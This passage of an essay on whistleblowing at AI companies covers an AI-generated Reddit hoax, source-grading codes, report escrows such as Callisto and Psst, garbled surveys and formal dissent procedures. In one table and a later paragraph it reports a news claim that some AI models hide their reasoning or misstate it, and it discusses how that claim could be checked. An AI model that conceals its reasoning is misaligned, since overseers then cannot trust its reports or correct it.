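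Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect SynthID, and got the reply that "most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI". When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the man said goodbye and later deleted his account on Signal, where they had been messaging. A former engineer at a ridesharing company read the paper and found various mistakes. He said companies run experiments and report them in narrow documents, and don't write down sinister plans.

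The badge also wrongly read "Uber Eats"; a real one would read "Uber", according to Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated*. AI-text detectors were less helpful. The Verge tried several on the 586-word post, and they gave conflicting results, according to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*.

Some of the signs that made people suspicious would also fit someone making an honest report. Readers noticed that the post was in much better English than the man's replies, but a frightened employee who asks a chatbot to disguise her style will show the same difference. She may also refuse to give her name or involve a colleague. The SynthID result was ambiguous by itself, because using Google's AI to blur the name on a real badge might produce the same result. The badge's wording and the engineer's opinion were better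 evidence because both involved comparing the man's material with facts about Uber that didn't come from him.

By then the hoax had reached a large audience. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) reports more than 87,000 upvotes and about 5,000 comments on Reddit, and over 36 million views on X. Some news outlets gave the allegations credibility before journalists exposed the fake evidence, according to Jones (2026) in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* says The Verge was still displaying an early post asking readers which company they thought the allegations were about.

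The post didn't name a company, but on 3 January DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, denied that it described his. An Uber executive also issued a denial. DoorDash published an article about how it differed from the app in the post, partly so that AI chatbots would find it. On 6 January, Pringle (2026) still called the post unverified in Fortune. Nobody seems to have estimated how much money the hoax cost. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Newton that it had taken hours he could have spent on real leads.

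Newton used to trust a document like this partly because faking one took so much work. He now estimates that an AI system can produce the paper in minutes and the badge in seconds. An internal channel can check such a paper more easily than he could, because it can search the company's files for the title. If the forger had sent his paper to Uber's own hotline, a compliance officer could probably have dismissed it within hours.

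### Grading the source and the information separately

Newton had to judge whether the man was an insider and whether the accusations were true. Intelligence agencies grade these separately, giving each item a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. The British Admiralty developed this system, known as the Admiralty code, during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it.

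| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter depends largely on the source's record. A first message from an unknown person gets an F, which means only that nobody can judge yet how reliable the source is. An E is worse, because it means the source has a history of bad information. If the employee who signs as "Cedar" has already sent one accurate report, she might get a C.

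In the invented case, the message about the wrong checkpoint might begin as F3. If the cluster's records show a test of checkpoint 41 and none of 44, the grade becomes F1. The letter stays the same because the company has learned nothing about the sender. If a trusted colleague made the same accusation after misreading the log, it could get a B5.

Graders find it hard to keep the two scales separate. They tend to choose matching pairs such as A1 and B2, and they let their opinion of the source influence the number. When US Army captains used the code in two different exercises in the 1970s, their answers did not clearly agree in about a third of cases. A channel can help keep the scales separate by having intake staff choose the letter and an investigator choose the number without seeing the letter.

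Using several raters also helps. *Better Together* tested a different set of criteria, which American agencies use to judge the quality of written analysis. Fifteen trained people rated 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable, but the reliability of group averages was good to excellent, and the paper recommends at least three raters. In a reporting channel, the raters can work from the intake staff's summary.

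A forger who knows what readers already suspect can earn a 2 without any evidence, because the rating covers unconfirmed information that is logical and consistent with what is already known. The food-delivery post fitted this description well. Newton mentions that DoorDash had taken drivers' tips and that Uber had used secret software to avoid law enforcement, so the new accusations were easy to believe. Investigators should therefore be slow to act on a 2 if its only support is that the story fits the company's reputation.

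### Does checking make up for anonymity?

If anonymous channels attract more false reports, a company might do better to accept only signed ones. To see how checking affects that choice, suppose 20 of a company's 100 teams have a safety defect.

With signed reports only, 30% of the defective teams produce a true report, and 2% of the other 80 produce a false one. With anonymous reports, people at 60% of the defective teams make a true report, and mistaken or malicious people at 10% of the others make a false one. The investigators then run a check that removes three quarters of the false reports and, by mistake, a tenth of the true ones.

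| Channel | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 6 | 1.6 | 79% |
| Anonymous | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Anonymous, after the check | 10.8 | 2 | 84% |
| Signed, after the check | 5.4 | 0.4 | 93% |

After the check, the anonymous reports are more accurate than the unchecked signed reports and reveal nearly twice as many defects. Checked signed reports are the most accurate, but they miss more than 14 of the 20 defects. A company that mainly wants to find dangerous mistakes should prefer checked anonymous reports, though one that only wants to avoid accusing innocent people might reasonably choose otherwise.

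The check keeps 90% of true reports and 25% of false ones, so passing it multiplies the odds that a report is true by 0.90 ÷ 0.25, or 3.6. Anonymous reports start at odds of 12 to 8, or 1.5. Passing the check raises those odds to 1.5 × 3.6 = 5.4, which is an 84% chance of being true. The same check would raise a message with a 40% chance of being right, such as the one from a proven insider in the earlier example, to about 71%.

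The check has to remove at least 64% of the false reports for the anonymous channel to match the 79% accuracy of unchecked signed reports. It also makes more work for investigators, who have 20 reports to examine instead of 7.6. If easily made AI forgeries tripled the false reports to 24, six would pass the check, and the share of true reports among those that pass would fall to 64%.

Reports of rarer defects are even less likely to be true. If only 5 of the 100 teams had a defect, the anonymous channel would receive 3 true reports and 9.5 false ones, and just over half of those that passed the check would be true. Because a report that passes a quick check may still be wrong, the company needs stronger evidence before it disciplines anyone. It should also keep a record of the reports that fail, because some are true but concern tests whose logs have disappeared.

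### Checking a news story from outside

Newspaper readers can't ask for a test log, but Mills's November 2026 story shows how much they can check without one. The story relied on more than two dozen unnamed people, and the public can check some of its claims much more fully than others.

| Claim in the story | Support given | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models are far more powerful than released ones | Unnamed sources | Mathematical work the companies have attributed to unreleased models |
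| The gap between the models' abilities and human control is growing | Unnamed sources | Public warnings from company leaders |
| Some models hide their reasoning or give a false account of it | Unnamed researchers and other sources | Nothing in the story |
| Many employees doubt that the internal models can be released safely | More than two dozen unnamed sources | Open letters and posts that express related worries |
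| Executives are out of touch with the risks | "Multiple" unnamed employees | Nothing in the story |

The mathematical claim is the easiest to check. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check the proof line by line without trusting anyone at Anthropic. A correct proof would show that the model is capable, but not whether anyone can control it.

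Both companies also replied on the record. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. These replies fit the story's general picture, but in the parts Mills quotes, neither company confirms or denies that its models hide their reasoning, so readers should not take the replies as agreement with that claim.

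The word "many" is especially hard to check. Two dozen people would be about 0.4% of those who listed Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn, though they may have been describing the views of many colleagues. The story is good evidence that the debate is happening, but much weaker evidence of how many employees are on each side.

Readers can't judge the reliability of any of the sources, so they would have to grade each one F. But they can grade Mills herself by checking whether her earlier stories held up, much as eighteenth-century readers could judge Junius.

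A director at either company could ask for the tests in which models allegedly concealed their reasoning, and have an engineer from outside the team compare what each model wrote with what it did. Until a company publishes the test records, or an employee describes the tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, an outside reader has little reason to grade the claim of concealment above a 3.

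## Allowing for self-interest and combining several reports

When records can't settle a claim, a recipient can learn less than one might expect from the reporter's motives or from whether others have noticed the same problem. Reporters with bad motives are often right, and five people may agree only because they all heard the story from the same colleague.

### Motive and truth

An employee at an AI company may report a problem for reasons other than concern about safety. She may be angry about a missed promotion, or belong to a team that competes with the evaluators for computing time. She may own shares in a rival company or hope for a reward. She may also believe that nobody should build more capable models, and so find every ambiguous test result alarming. Her motives don't change facts such as which version of the model the company tested.

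A reporter's motive affects how far an unchecked report should change the recipient's mind. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 tests have a serious fault. A colleague with no stake would report 40% of the faulty tests and mistakenly report 5% of the sound ones, which makes eight true reports and four false ones. A colleague with a grudge against the evaluation team would report 80% and 30%, which makes 16 true reports and 24 false ones. The recipient should be less ready to believe the colleague with the grudge, since only 40% of her reports are true, compared with 67% of the other's. But if he ignores her, he misses reports of 16 faulty tests, twice as many as the other colleague would find.

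A reporter's motive matters most for claims that nobody can check, such as what an executive said in a meeting, and hardly matters once an investigator has checked the claim, for example by comparing the tested model with the released one.

A committed reporter is also more likely to leave out evidence than to invent it. An employee who wants to stop a release might send a genuine log of the first test and not mention that the team repeated the test. The investigator should ask her what evidence there is against her claim, and look for it himself.

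A grudge can also result from raising a concern. An employee who is left out of meetings after raising one will probably be angry by the time she files a formal report. Her anger is a poor reason to doubt what she noticed before anyone mistreated her.

### The company's interest in dismissing a report

The company has motives too, and usually has more money at stake. If it accepts that it tested the wrong version, it may have to delay a release, correct a public document and admit a breach of SB 53.

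An accused person can often shift attention from the evidence to the accuser. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) observe in *Information Escrows*, a law review article mainly about sexual harassment, that people accused of it routinely attack their accuser's credibility. An AI company can do the same by calling a reporter disgruntled or pointing out that she holds shares in a competitor.

Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, has sued its owner, Meta, alleging that it ignored major security flaws. He might win money from the lawsuit and Meta might lose it, so an outsider can't use self-interest to choose between their accounts.

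A channel can limit the effect of these attacks by withholding information about the reporter's motives until the investigator has compared the records. The investigator should then ask the same questions about whoever says there is no problem, including whether that person's bonus depends on the release. If an executive wants to close a case because the reporter is bitter, the channel's rules can require him to name the record that shows she is wrong.

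### Rewards

Some American laws deliberately give people a financial motive to report wrongdoing. Ayres and Unkovic explain that the SEC's programme pays 10% to 30% of the proceeds when original information leads to successful enforcement, or $5 million to $15 million on a $50 million penalty. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep up to 30% of the proceeds, but only if they are the first to bring the claim.

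Critics of rewards usually say they attract false reports, and Venice's experience supports this, since its rewards drew people who hoped for an easy profit. The SEC discourages false reports by paying only after it has won a case and by requiring even anonymous tipsters to sign a statement under penalty of perjury. Someone who invents a fraud risks prosecution and earns nothing unless investigators happen to find a real one.

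Someone with a vague suspicion has much more reason to send a tip than someone planning to lie. Sending it takes little effort, she can't be convicted of perjury for an honest mistake, and she could receive a large reward if she is right. Rewards like the SEC's therefore probably attract more weak tips than deliberate lies, though this is inferred from the rules, not measured.

To learn whether rewards encourage false tips, researchers would need to compare the share of tips that proved correct with and without a reward, for similar offences. A rise in the number of tips would not be enough evidence, because a successful reward also attracts more true tips. The comparison could still mislead researchers if the agency had too few investigators to check the extra tips properly.

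Rewards can also affect when people report. A tipster who would receive a percentage of the penalty has some reason to wait while the fraud grows. If only the first claimant is paid, she has a reason to hurry, but also to avoid telling colleagues who could support her.

Copying the SEC's formula would do little for AI safety. SB 53 caps the penalty for a breach such as a false safety statement at $1 million, so a 30% award would be at most $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $1.7 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. A company that wants more reports could instead promise that nobody will lose equity for making an honest report. This would remove a financial risk for honest employees without rewarding false reports.

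### Waiting for a second report

Many people would support an accusation but don't want to make it first. Ayres and Unkovic compare them to hungry penguins at the edge of an ice floe, each waiting for another to find out whether there is a killer whale in the water.

Their remedy is an escrow, in which a third party holds each allegation and releases it only when another person has made a matching one. Someone who deposits an allegation doesn't know whether she is the first, but she knows she won't be the only accuser if it is released. An escrow also makes copying harder, because a depositor normally can't know what earlier depositors wrote, whereas anyone can imitate the details of a public accusation.

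Suppose five employees know that the company tested the wrong version, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it alone. The chance that nobody reports is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of at least one report. Now suppose that each has a 50% chance of depositing a report in a two-person escrow. The escrow stays closed if nobody deposits (1 chance in 32) or if only one person does (5 in 32). It opens in the other 26 cases, or 81% of the time.

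In the last column of the table, witnesses have both options. Each has a 10% chance of reporting directly and a 40% chance of using the escrow.

| Witnesses | Direct reports only | Escrow only | Both options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 25% | 35% |
| 3 | 27% | 50% | 58% |
| 5 | 41% | 81% | 84% |
| 10 | 65% | 99% | 99% |

A sole witness can never open the escrow, however serious her report, so Ayres and Unkovic want depositors to remain free to report directly at any time.

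The benefit also depends on how much more willing the escrow makes people to report. With five witnesses, each needs about a 27% chance of depositing a report for the escrow to do as well as direct reporting at 10%. The calculation also assumes that the witnesses decide independently. If a rumour about surveillance frightens all five at once, having five witnesses helps much less.

Ayres and Unkovic ran a similar simulation for universities, in which professors harassed between one and four students. They had no data on how students would use an escrow, so they asked professors and students informally for estimates. In the simulation, 10% of victims reported directly when there was no escrow. When an escrow was available, 5% of those victims used it instead, and 15% of the victims who would have stayed silent deposited a complaint.

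A harasser's average chance of being investigated rose from 27.3% to 31.2%. But professors who had harassed only one student became 5% less likely to be investigated, because some of their victims put a complaint in the escrow that nobody could match. About 74% of all deposits were never matched. When Ayres and Unkovic raised the threshold to three people, that share rose to 97.1%, and investigations became slightly rarer than with no escrow. An escrow also did slight harm when 70% of victims were already willing to report directly.

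### False deposits

Two colluding liars can open a two-person escrow as easily as two honest witnesses can. A single liar can also open one if the system lets her create two accounts. A channel can stop the single liar by requiring each depositor to prove that she is a different member of staff, for instance with a ring signature whose tag is the same for all her messages about a case. Proof of membership can't show that two employees didn't plan their stories together.

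Ayres and Unkovic suggest checking whether the depositors could easily have met. Two former students who attended a university in different years and live in different cities are unlikely to have colluded. But two engineers who sit next to each other could easily have colluded, so the investigator has to question them separately and rely more on the company's records.

A dishonest depositor might also submit a false allegation to find out whether someone else has already complained. Ayres and Unkovic would discourage this by barring depositors from withdrawing an allegation for a year or two.

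They also worry that an escrow could harm people who never use it. If authorities get used to receiving accusations in pairs, they may take a single direct report less seriously, which would in effect let anyone do wrong once without consequences.

Delay also harms accused people, who may first hear of an allegation years later, when their memories have faded but the accuser still has a written account. Ayres and Unkovic would let them deposit their own accounts in advance, though someone who has done nothing wrong may not know he needs to. At an AI company, keeping every evaluation log for several years would protect both sides better.

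### How Callisto and Psst match reports

Callisto, a non-profit that helps survivors of sexual assault, turned the escrow idea into software. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a design in which a user identifies the person who assaulted her by entering an email address, telephone number or social media address. Her computer encrypts her account of the assault before sending it. A match requires two users to name the same person.

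The encryption relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one does not. Here is a version with small numbers:

1. The user's computer and Callisto's key server together turn the accused person's address into a long, random-looking value. The key server never learns the address, and the same address always produces the same value.
2. Her computer uses that value to choose a line, say y = 3x + 7. The number 7 is the key that can unlock her entry.
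3. Her account number gives her a position on the line. If it is 2, her point is (2, 13). Her computer submits that point in encrypted form.
4. Another user names the same person, so her computer chooses the same line. Her account number is 5, and her point is (5, 22).
5. Callisto's database notices that two entries carry the same label, which also comes from the accused person's address. A lawyer can then decrypt both points, work out that the line rises by 3 at each step, and follow it back to 7.

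Infinitely many lines pass through (2, 13), so no one can learn anything about the key from that point alone. If the first user submits a second entry about the same person, she produces the same point again, so she can't create a match by herself.

After a match, each user gets an outside lawyer who can read her entry and advise her. Callisto's staff never hold a key to the identifying details, so a court can't make them decrypt them. The lawyers do have keys, but legal privilege should protect what they read. Callisto sends nothing to the authorities, and it tells university administrators that its matching service is not a reporting service and that any formal action has to come from the survivor.

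Anyone who stole the key server's secret could test likely names one by one to find out whom users had accused. Callisto splits the secret between two servers to make it harder to steal.

Psst, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in technology companies and government, runs a similar service called the Safe. According to Psst, version 1.0 matches deposits by company and area of work. The Safe leaves those two fields unencrypted for Psst's legal team, who also hold the key to the rest of each deposit. They decrypt a matched deposit and contact its author if she has asked for advice if there is a match, but they don't tell her who else is involved. She can also ask to speak to a lawyer without waiting for a match, and can remain anonymous if she gives a contact address that doesn't identify her.

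*Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reported that the legal team was still matching deposits by hand in August 2025. Jennifer Gibson, Psst's co-founder, told TIME that she would like secure language models to do the matching, so that even she could not see an unmatched deposit. In *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab describes a prototype it has built that would come closer to this. The prototype divides each encrypted report among independent servers, which release the pieces only after enough matching reports arrive.

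| System | What has to match | Who can read a report before a match | Who can read it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callisto, 2018 design | The accused person's email address, telephone number or social media address | Only its author | Her outside lawyer; a Callisto lawyer sees only her state, the type of misconduct and the accused person's industry |
| Psst Safe, version 1.0 | Company and area of work | The legal team sees those two fields and holds the key to the rest | The legal team |
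| ASML prototype | Company and type of issue | Only its author, unless the servers collude | The recipient she chose |

A Psst depositor relies on the legal team to keep its promise, while a Callisto user relies mostly on the encryption. But Psst has an advantage for complicated safety concerns, because a lawyer can notice that two differently worded deposits describe the same problem.

Callisto's matching would work badly in the invented case because the employee may not know who was responsible for the wrong test. Matching by company and type of issue would be too broad. Two OpenAI employees might both use the label "AI safety", one for a test of the wrong version and the other for poor protection of model weights. Their reports would match without supporting each other. An AI company's escrow could ask for the name of the model and the stage of work, such as testing or release, and have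 a lawyer confirm that matched reports concern the same event.

An escrow also needs a lot of users. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that 55 employees, including Baig, deposited material in a test version of Psst's Safe during the service's first year. With so few depositors across the whole technology industry, many of them probably had nobody to be matched with.

### Deliberately noisy responses

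An escrow hides a report until somebody else makes one. Another way to protect a reporter is to make it hard to tell from the company's response whether anyone reported.

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models the head of an organisation, an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who sees what the agent does. The agent threatens to punish the monitor if the head intervenes. If the head intervenes only after a complaint, the agent can infer from any intervention that the monitor complained, so the threat works and the monitor stays silent. The head therefore has to obscure whether the monitor complained, by sometimes intervening without a complaint and sometimes not intervening after one.

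Suppose employees complain about 10% of a company's teams. If the company audits only those teams, every audited manager knows that somebody complained. If it also audits 30% of the other teams at random, it audits 37 teams out of every 100, and ten of those were the subject of a complaint. An audited manager then knows only that there is a 27% chance that somebody complained about their team.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise organisations to get people to complain first and increase enforcement later, without changing how much each intervention reveals. The company could begin by auditing 20% of the teams with complaints and 6% of the others. The chance that an audited team had a complaint would still be 27%. Once employees trusted the system, the company could raise the rates to 100% and 30% without making an audit more revealing. In the early stage, though, it would leave 80% of complaints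 without an audit, which is hard to justify if one of them concerns a catastrophic risk.

### The garment workers' survey

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a related idea with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed 2,245 workers at two of its factories by phone, with a response rate of 63%. They asked whether workers' direct supervisors had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually.

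Some workers answered the questions directly. For others, the survey system used hard garbling, which means it automatically recorded a random share of answers as "yes", whatever the worker said. If the answers leaked, a worker with a recorded "yes" could plausibly say the system had put it there. Boudreau and colleagues also tried having interviewers chat with workers first to build trust, and not asking for the names of supervisors and teams. They randomly assigned workers to nine combinations of these methods.

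| Supervisor's behaviour | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Estimated rate in all garbled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | 7.7% |

The estimates in the last column exclude the automatic answers. Friendly conversation and leaving out team names had only weak effects.

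Older surveys protected people by having them roll a die in private. A respondent might have to say "yes" if it landed on 1 or 2, and answer truthfully otherwise. But a frightened worker can ignore the die and say "no", and if enough people do that, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Hard garbling avoids this because the worker can't control the garbling.

An analyst can correct the total for the forced answers. Suppose the system forces 20% of answers to "yes" and records 32% as "yes". If t is the share of workers who really answered "yes", then 0.32 = 0.20 + 0.80t, so t is 15%. Among 1,000 workers, 150 say "yes" and 850 say "no", and the system changes 170 of the 850 to "yes". Of the 320 recorded as "yes", only 150, or 47%, really gave that answer. The company therefore has a reasonable estimate of how common the problem is, but can't fairly punish a supervisor over one recorded "yes".

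The randomised comparison is good evidence that fear had kept many workers silent. It doesn't show that every additional complaint was true, because nobody checked individual answers and garbling protects people who make false complaints as well as those who make true ones. Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue that an organisation can still put bounds on its estimate of wrongdoing, even if some people have reasons to misreport. The survey asked workers about their own experience of harassment, and engineers might respond differently to questions about a model.

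If at least one worker on a team had experienced sexual harassment, the estimated chance that the team had a second victim was only 8%. For threats, it was 17%. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring several victims to come forward would miss most cases, which should worry anyone who plans to rely on an escrow.

### When several reports count as one

Suppose a recipient thinks there is a 10% chance that a test was faulty, and that a report is four times as likely if the test was faulty than if it wasn't. One report raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. A second independent report raises the probability to 64%, and a third to 88%. If the second and third employees only repeat what the first told them, the probability stays at 31%.

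Honest people who have never spoken to each other can also make the same mistake. If the test log has the wrong version label, three engineers who read it separately will all report the wrong version. Their agreement shows that they read the log correctly, but it isn't evidence that the label was right. An investigator should ask each of them where they got the information and when they first heard of the problem, then count the separate sources of evidence.

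People can also influence each other's reports without talking. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person in authority who decides whom to abuse, and potential victims who decide whether to accuse him. If conviction brings a severe punishment, abusing a second person becomes much riskier for him once he has abused one. A real victim therefore has some reason to think she is the only one. But people are more willing to accuse him if they expect others to do so, because an accusation with support is safer. Each person's report then depends partly on what she expects the others to do, and less on what happened to her.

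In the model, these two effects can make accusations almost uninformative and abuse common. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, find the same problem when a court combines accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one unspecified offence, and punishes him severely if so. They propose milder punishment as one remedy in the earlier paper. These mathematical results assume that people calculate carefully, and real employees may behave quite differently.

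Judging by the model, an executive who knows that an escrow needs two matching reports could get around it by pressing only one evaluator to soften a result. He would have less reason to do this if the channel acted on a single report, starting with a modest step such as checking the records.

### Methods for a team of twelve

Most of these methods are harder to use in small AI teams. If three of the twelve people on the evaluation team know about the wrong version, an optional escrow could still help, because it raises the chance of a report from 27% to 58% on the earlier assumptions. If only one person knows, the escrow can only delay her report. The operator should therefore ask each depositor for a date, such as the model's planned release, after which a lawyer will contact her about reporting alone. The operator shouldn't publish the number of deposits for such a small team, because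 a manager who saw it rise from zero to one might guess who made the deposit.

A garbled survey of twelve people is almost useless. With 20% forced answers, an estimate of 15% would have a margin of error of about 33 percentage points, compared with about two points for a survey of 3,000 staff. Boudreau and colleagues reduce the error by fixing the number of automatic answers in each team, but this protects workers less if the data leak. A company could sensibly use a garbled survey to ask all its staff whether, in the past three months, anyone had pressured them to leave out a safety result. The company would learn how common the problem was, but not which test to repeat.

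Random audits suit a small team much better, because an auditor compares records and doesn't need several people to speak up. A company that releases ten models a year could check the test records of three chosen at random, and of any model that somebody has reported.

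## Resolving a safety disagreement and answering the reporter

The reporter and the company can still disagree after an investigator has established every fact in a report. Suppose the employee in the invented case was right that the company tested checkpoint 41 and released checkpoint 44. The test has 100 questions about making biological weapons, and checkpoint 41 answered 31 correctly. The company now gives the same questions to checkpoint 44, which answers 42 correctly. The company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards at 50 correct answers.

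Nobody disputes these figures. The 100 questions are a small sample of what someone might ask, so the score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. There is roughly a 1-in-20 chance that the model would score 50% or more on a much longer test. The head of evaluations thinks that chance is low enough to go ahead. The employee thinks it is far too high when the possible harm is a mass killing. Checking the logs can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much risk is acceptable.

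A misconduct finding is simpler because the investigator compares what people did with a rule. If the company promised in its framework to test the final version, it broke that promise, and the employee is right about the misconduct even if the released model turns out to be harmless. If the company's only rule was to add safeguards at 50, releasing the model at 42 broke no rule, even if it was reckless.

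More evidence sometimes narrows a disagreement like this one. A test with 400 questions would halve the margin of error, and if the model scored 42% again, a true score of 50% would be very unlikely. But somebody would have to write 300 new questions, and the two sides may also disagree about whether to withhold the model until the larger test is done.

### OpenAI's review of safety concerns

In OpenAI's review of safety concerns, the Compliance team asks whether "the right decision makers" are making or have made the decision in question, and whether they had enough information. The team does not decide whether a model is safe enough, and the review is not a formal investigation. The company also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it was well-intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If so, it tells them, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

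There are good reasons for this approach. In the invented case, the executive who approved the release may have read the safety document and believed that 31 was the released model's score. Reviewers could discover that within a day, give him the correct figure and have him decide again. Compliance staff have no special ability to choose an acceptable level of risk and are not accountable for choosing one. An employee can also ask for a review without accusing a colleague of anything.

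An executive can pass both parts of OpenAI's test and still make a bad decision, for example by releasing the model despite knowing about the score of 42 and the 1-in-20 chance. OpenAI does not define "sufficient information" or say who should decide when the usual decision-maker's bonus depends on the release. It does not promise to give the employee reasons for the decision, and, as AIWI noted, its policy mentions no appeal.

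OpenAI's review is therefore a sensible first step, but the decision-maker then needs to explain in writing why the risk is acceptable, and someone else needs to be able to examine that explanation. Two American government agencies have used formal procedures for professional disagreement, one since the 1970s and the other since 1980.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power plants, created its Differing Professional Opinion programme in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Employees and contractors can use it to challenge a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted. The current rules, from NRC (2023), work as follows:

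1. The employee normally discusses the problem with managers first. If that fails, she submits a form that sets out the agency's position, her own view, the consequences of ignoring it and some alternatives.
2. The programme's manager screens the form within ten business days and may spend another ten trying to settle the matter informally.
3. Within a further ten business days, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people. One comes from a list of names the employee may supply. None should have authority over her or, where possible, have helped to form the disputed position.
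4. The panel and the employee agree on a summary of the issues. The panel then examines records, interviews people and reports within 75 business days.
5. A senior official, usually the head of the office that issued the disputed document, has 30 business days to send her a written decision with reasons.
6. An employee, but not a contractor, can appeal within 15 business days to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

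The panel is not allowed to consider the employee's qualifications or possible motives. This rule suits a dispute about acceptable risk, because her reasons for making an argument don't affect whether it is good.

The programme does not accept anonymous submissions, since the panel has to talk to the person who disagrees. An employee who wants confidentiality can give an unsigned form to a manager who agrees to act as her surrogate and carry messages between her and the panel. An AI company could pass these messages through its anonymous mailbox, so that even the go-between would not need to know her name.

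The agency published enough about the programme for a watchdog group, the Project On Government Oversight, to assess it in *Stifling Dissent*. Some dissents have changed the agency's practice. The NRC rejected one employee's objection about reactor fuel, but his appeal in 2019 led the agency to clarify its policies and change several of its processes.

The record on retaliation is worse. In a 2016 survey of people who had used the programme, every respondent said that using it had harmed them, for instance by losing them responsibilities or a place in meetings. The survey must have been small, since only about three people a year used the programme between 2010 and 2018, and it measured what people believed had happened, not proven retaliation. But a regional director who had filed his own objection wrote in 2017 that senior executives had called these submissions "nuclear bombs". Employees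 who hear that are likely to keep their objections to themselves.

The process is also slow. NRC (2002), a review of the programme, recommended an appeal stage and a limit of 120 days, but POGO found that most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days. In one typical case, an employee objected to how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue about reactors' emergency cooling. According to NRC records, he submitted his objection on 6 October 2008 and the agency accepted it the same day. It appointed a panel on 4 November, the panel reported in March 2009, and the decision came in May, nearly eight months after he began. An appeal document followed in July.

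The current goals are 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal. Including the three weeks allowed for filing the appeal, the total is more than ten months. An AI company might release several new models in that time.

Critics also question the panel's independence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* points out that an employee can nominate only one of at least three members, so her nominee can always be outvoted. That seems fair, because a panel she controlled would be no more impartial than one the agency controlled. A larger problem is that the panel's conclusions do not bind the deciding official, who usually runs the office whose work she is challenging. The Department of Energy's version of the programme partly addresses this by requiring the decision-maker to get a senior official's approval before departing from the panel's recommendations, according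 to POGO.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's Dissent Channel, which grew out of arguments about the Vietnam War, gives diplomats a right to be heard by the department's leaders, but it has no independent panel. A diplomat sends a message to the Secretary of State's Policy Planning Staff, which has two working days to acknowledge it and 30 to 60 working days to reply substantively, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). The department forbids retaliation and relies on its inspector general to investigate it.

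POGO distinguishes channels like this one, which only have to make leaders aware of a disagreement, from those that have to reach a conclusion on it. A leader can read a message, do nothing and still have followed the rules. The duty to reply adds little if the reply doesn't have to address the concern. In 1974 a diplomat in Honduras complained about having to arrange female companionship for a visiting congressman. The department replied that its current guidance on congressional travel was adequate, according to History News Network. Former employees told POGO that more recent replies sometimes just restated existing policy.

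People disagree about how much the channel has achieved. The Congressional Research Service judged from the few public messages that the channel rarely affects policy. The best-known early message, an April 1971 telegram from the US consulate in Dhaka, asked the Nixon administration to act against the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh, but the administration did not change its policy. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, answer that messages have often prompted reviews, changed timetables or influenced how leaders thought about a problem years later. Both work for the department, and Holzer used to oversee the channel, so they know it well but also have a reason to defend it. The recent messages that they say led to new policies are still classified, so outsiders can't check that claim.

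The department's retired files held 404 messages when they were counted, and diplomats sent almost nine a year on average between 1972 and 2017. That is few for a large department, though this may be partly because diplomats can disagree openly in ordinary meetings.

The ban on retaliation has not always worked. In 1994 Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose her position on a visa for the leader of Sinn Féin. The inspector general confirmed the retaliation, and the Secretary of State reprimanded her, but POGO notes that she kept her job.

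Leaks have made the channel more influential and more dangerous to use. In 2016, a message about Syria signed by 51 officials reached the press, and John Kerry, then Secretary of State, met several of them to discuss it. The next year, a message against President Trump's travel ban, signed by more than 1,000 officials, also leaked. The White House press secretary said the signers should "get with the program or they can go". Berndt and Holzer argue that leaks turn the channel into a political weapon and make people less candid. But if every message stays secret, nobody outside the department can tell whether its leaders ignored a good warning.

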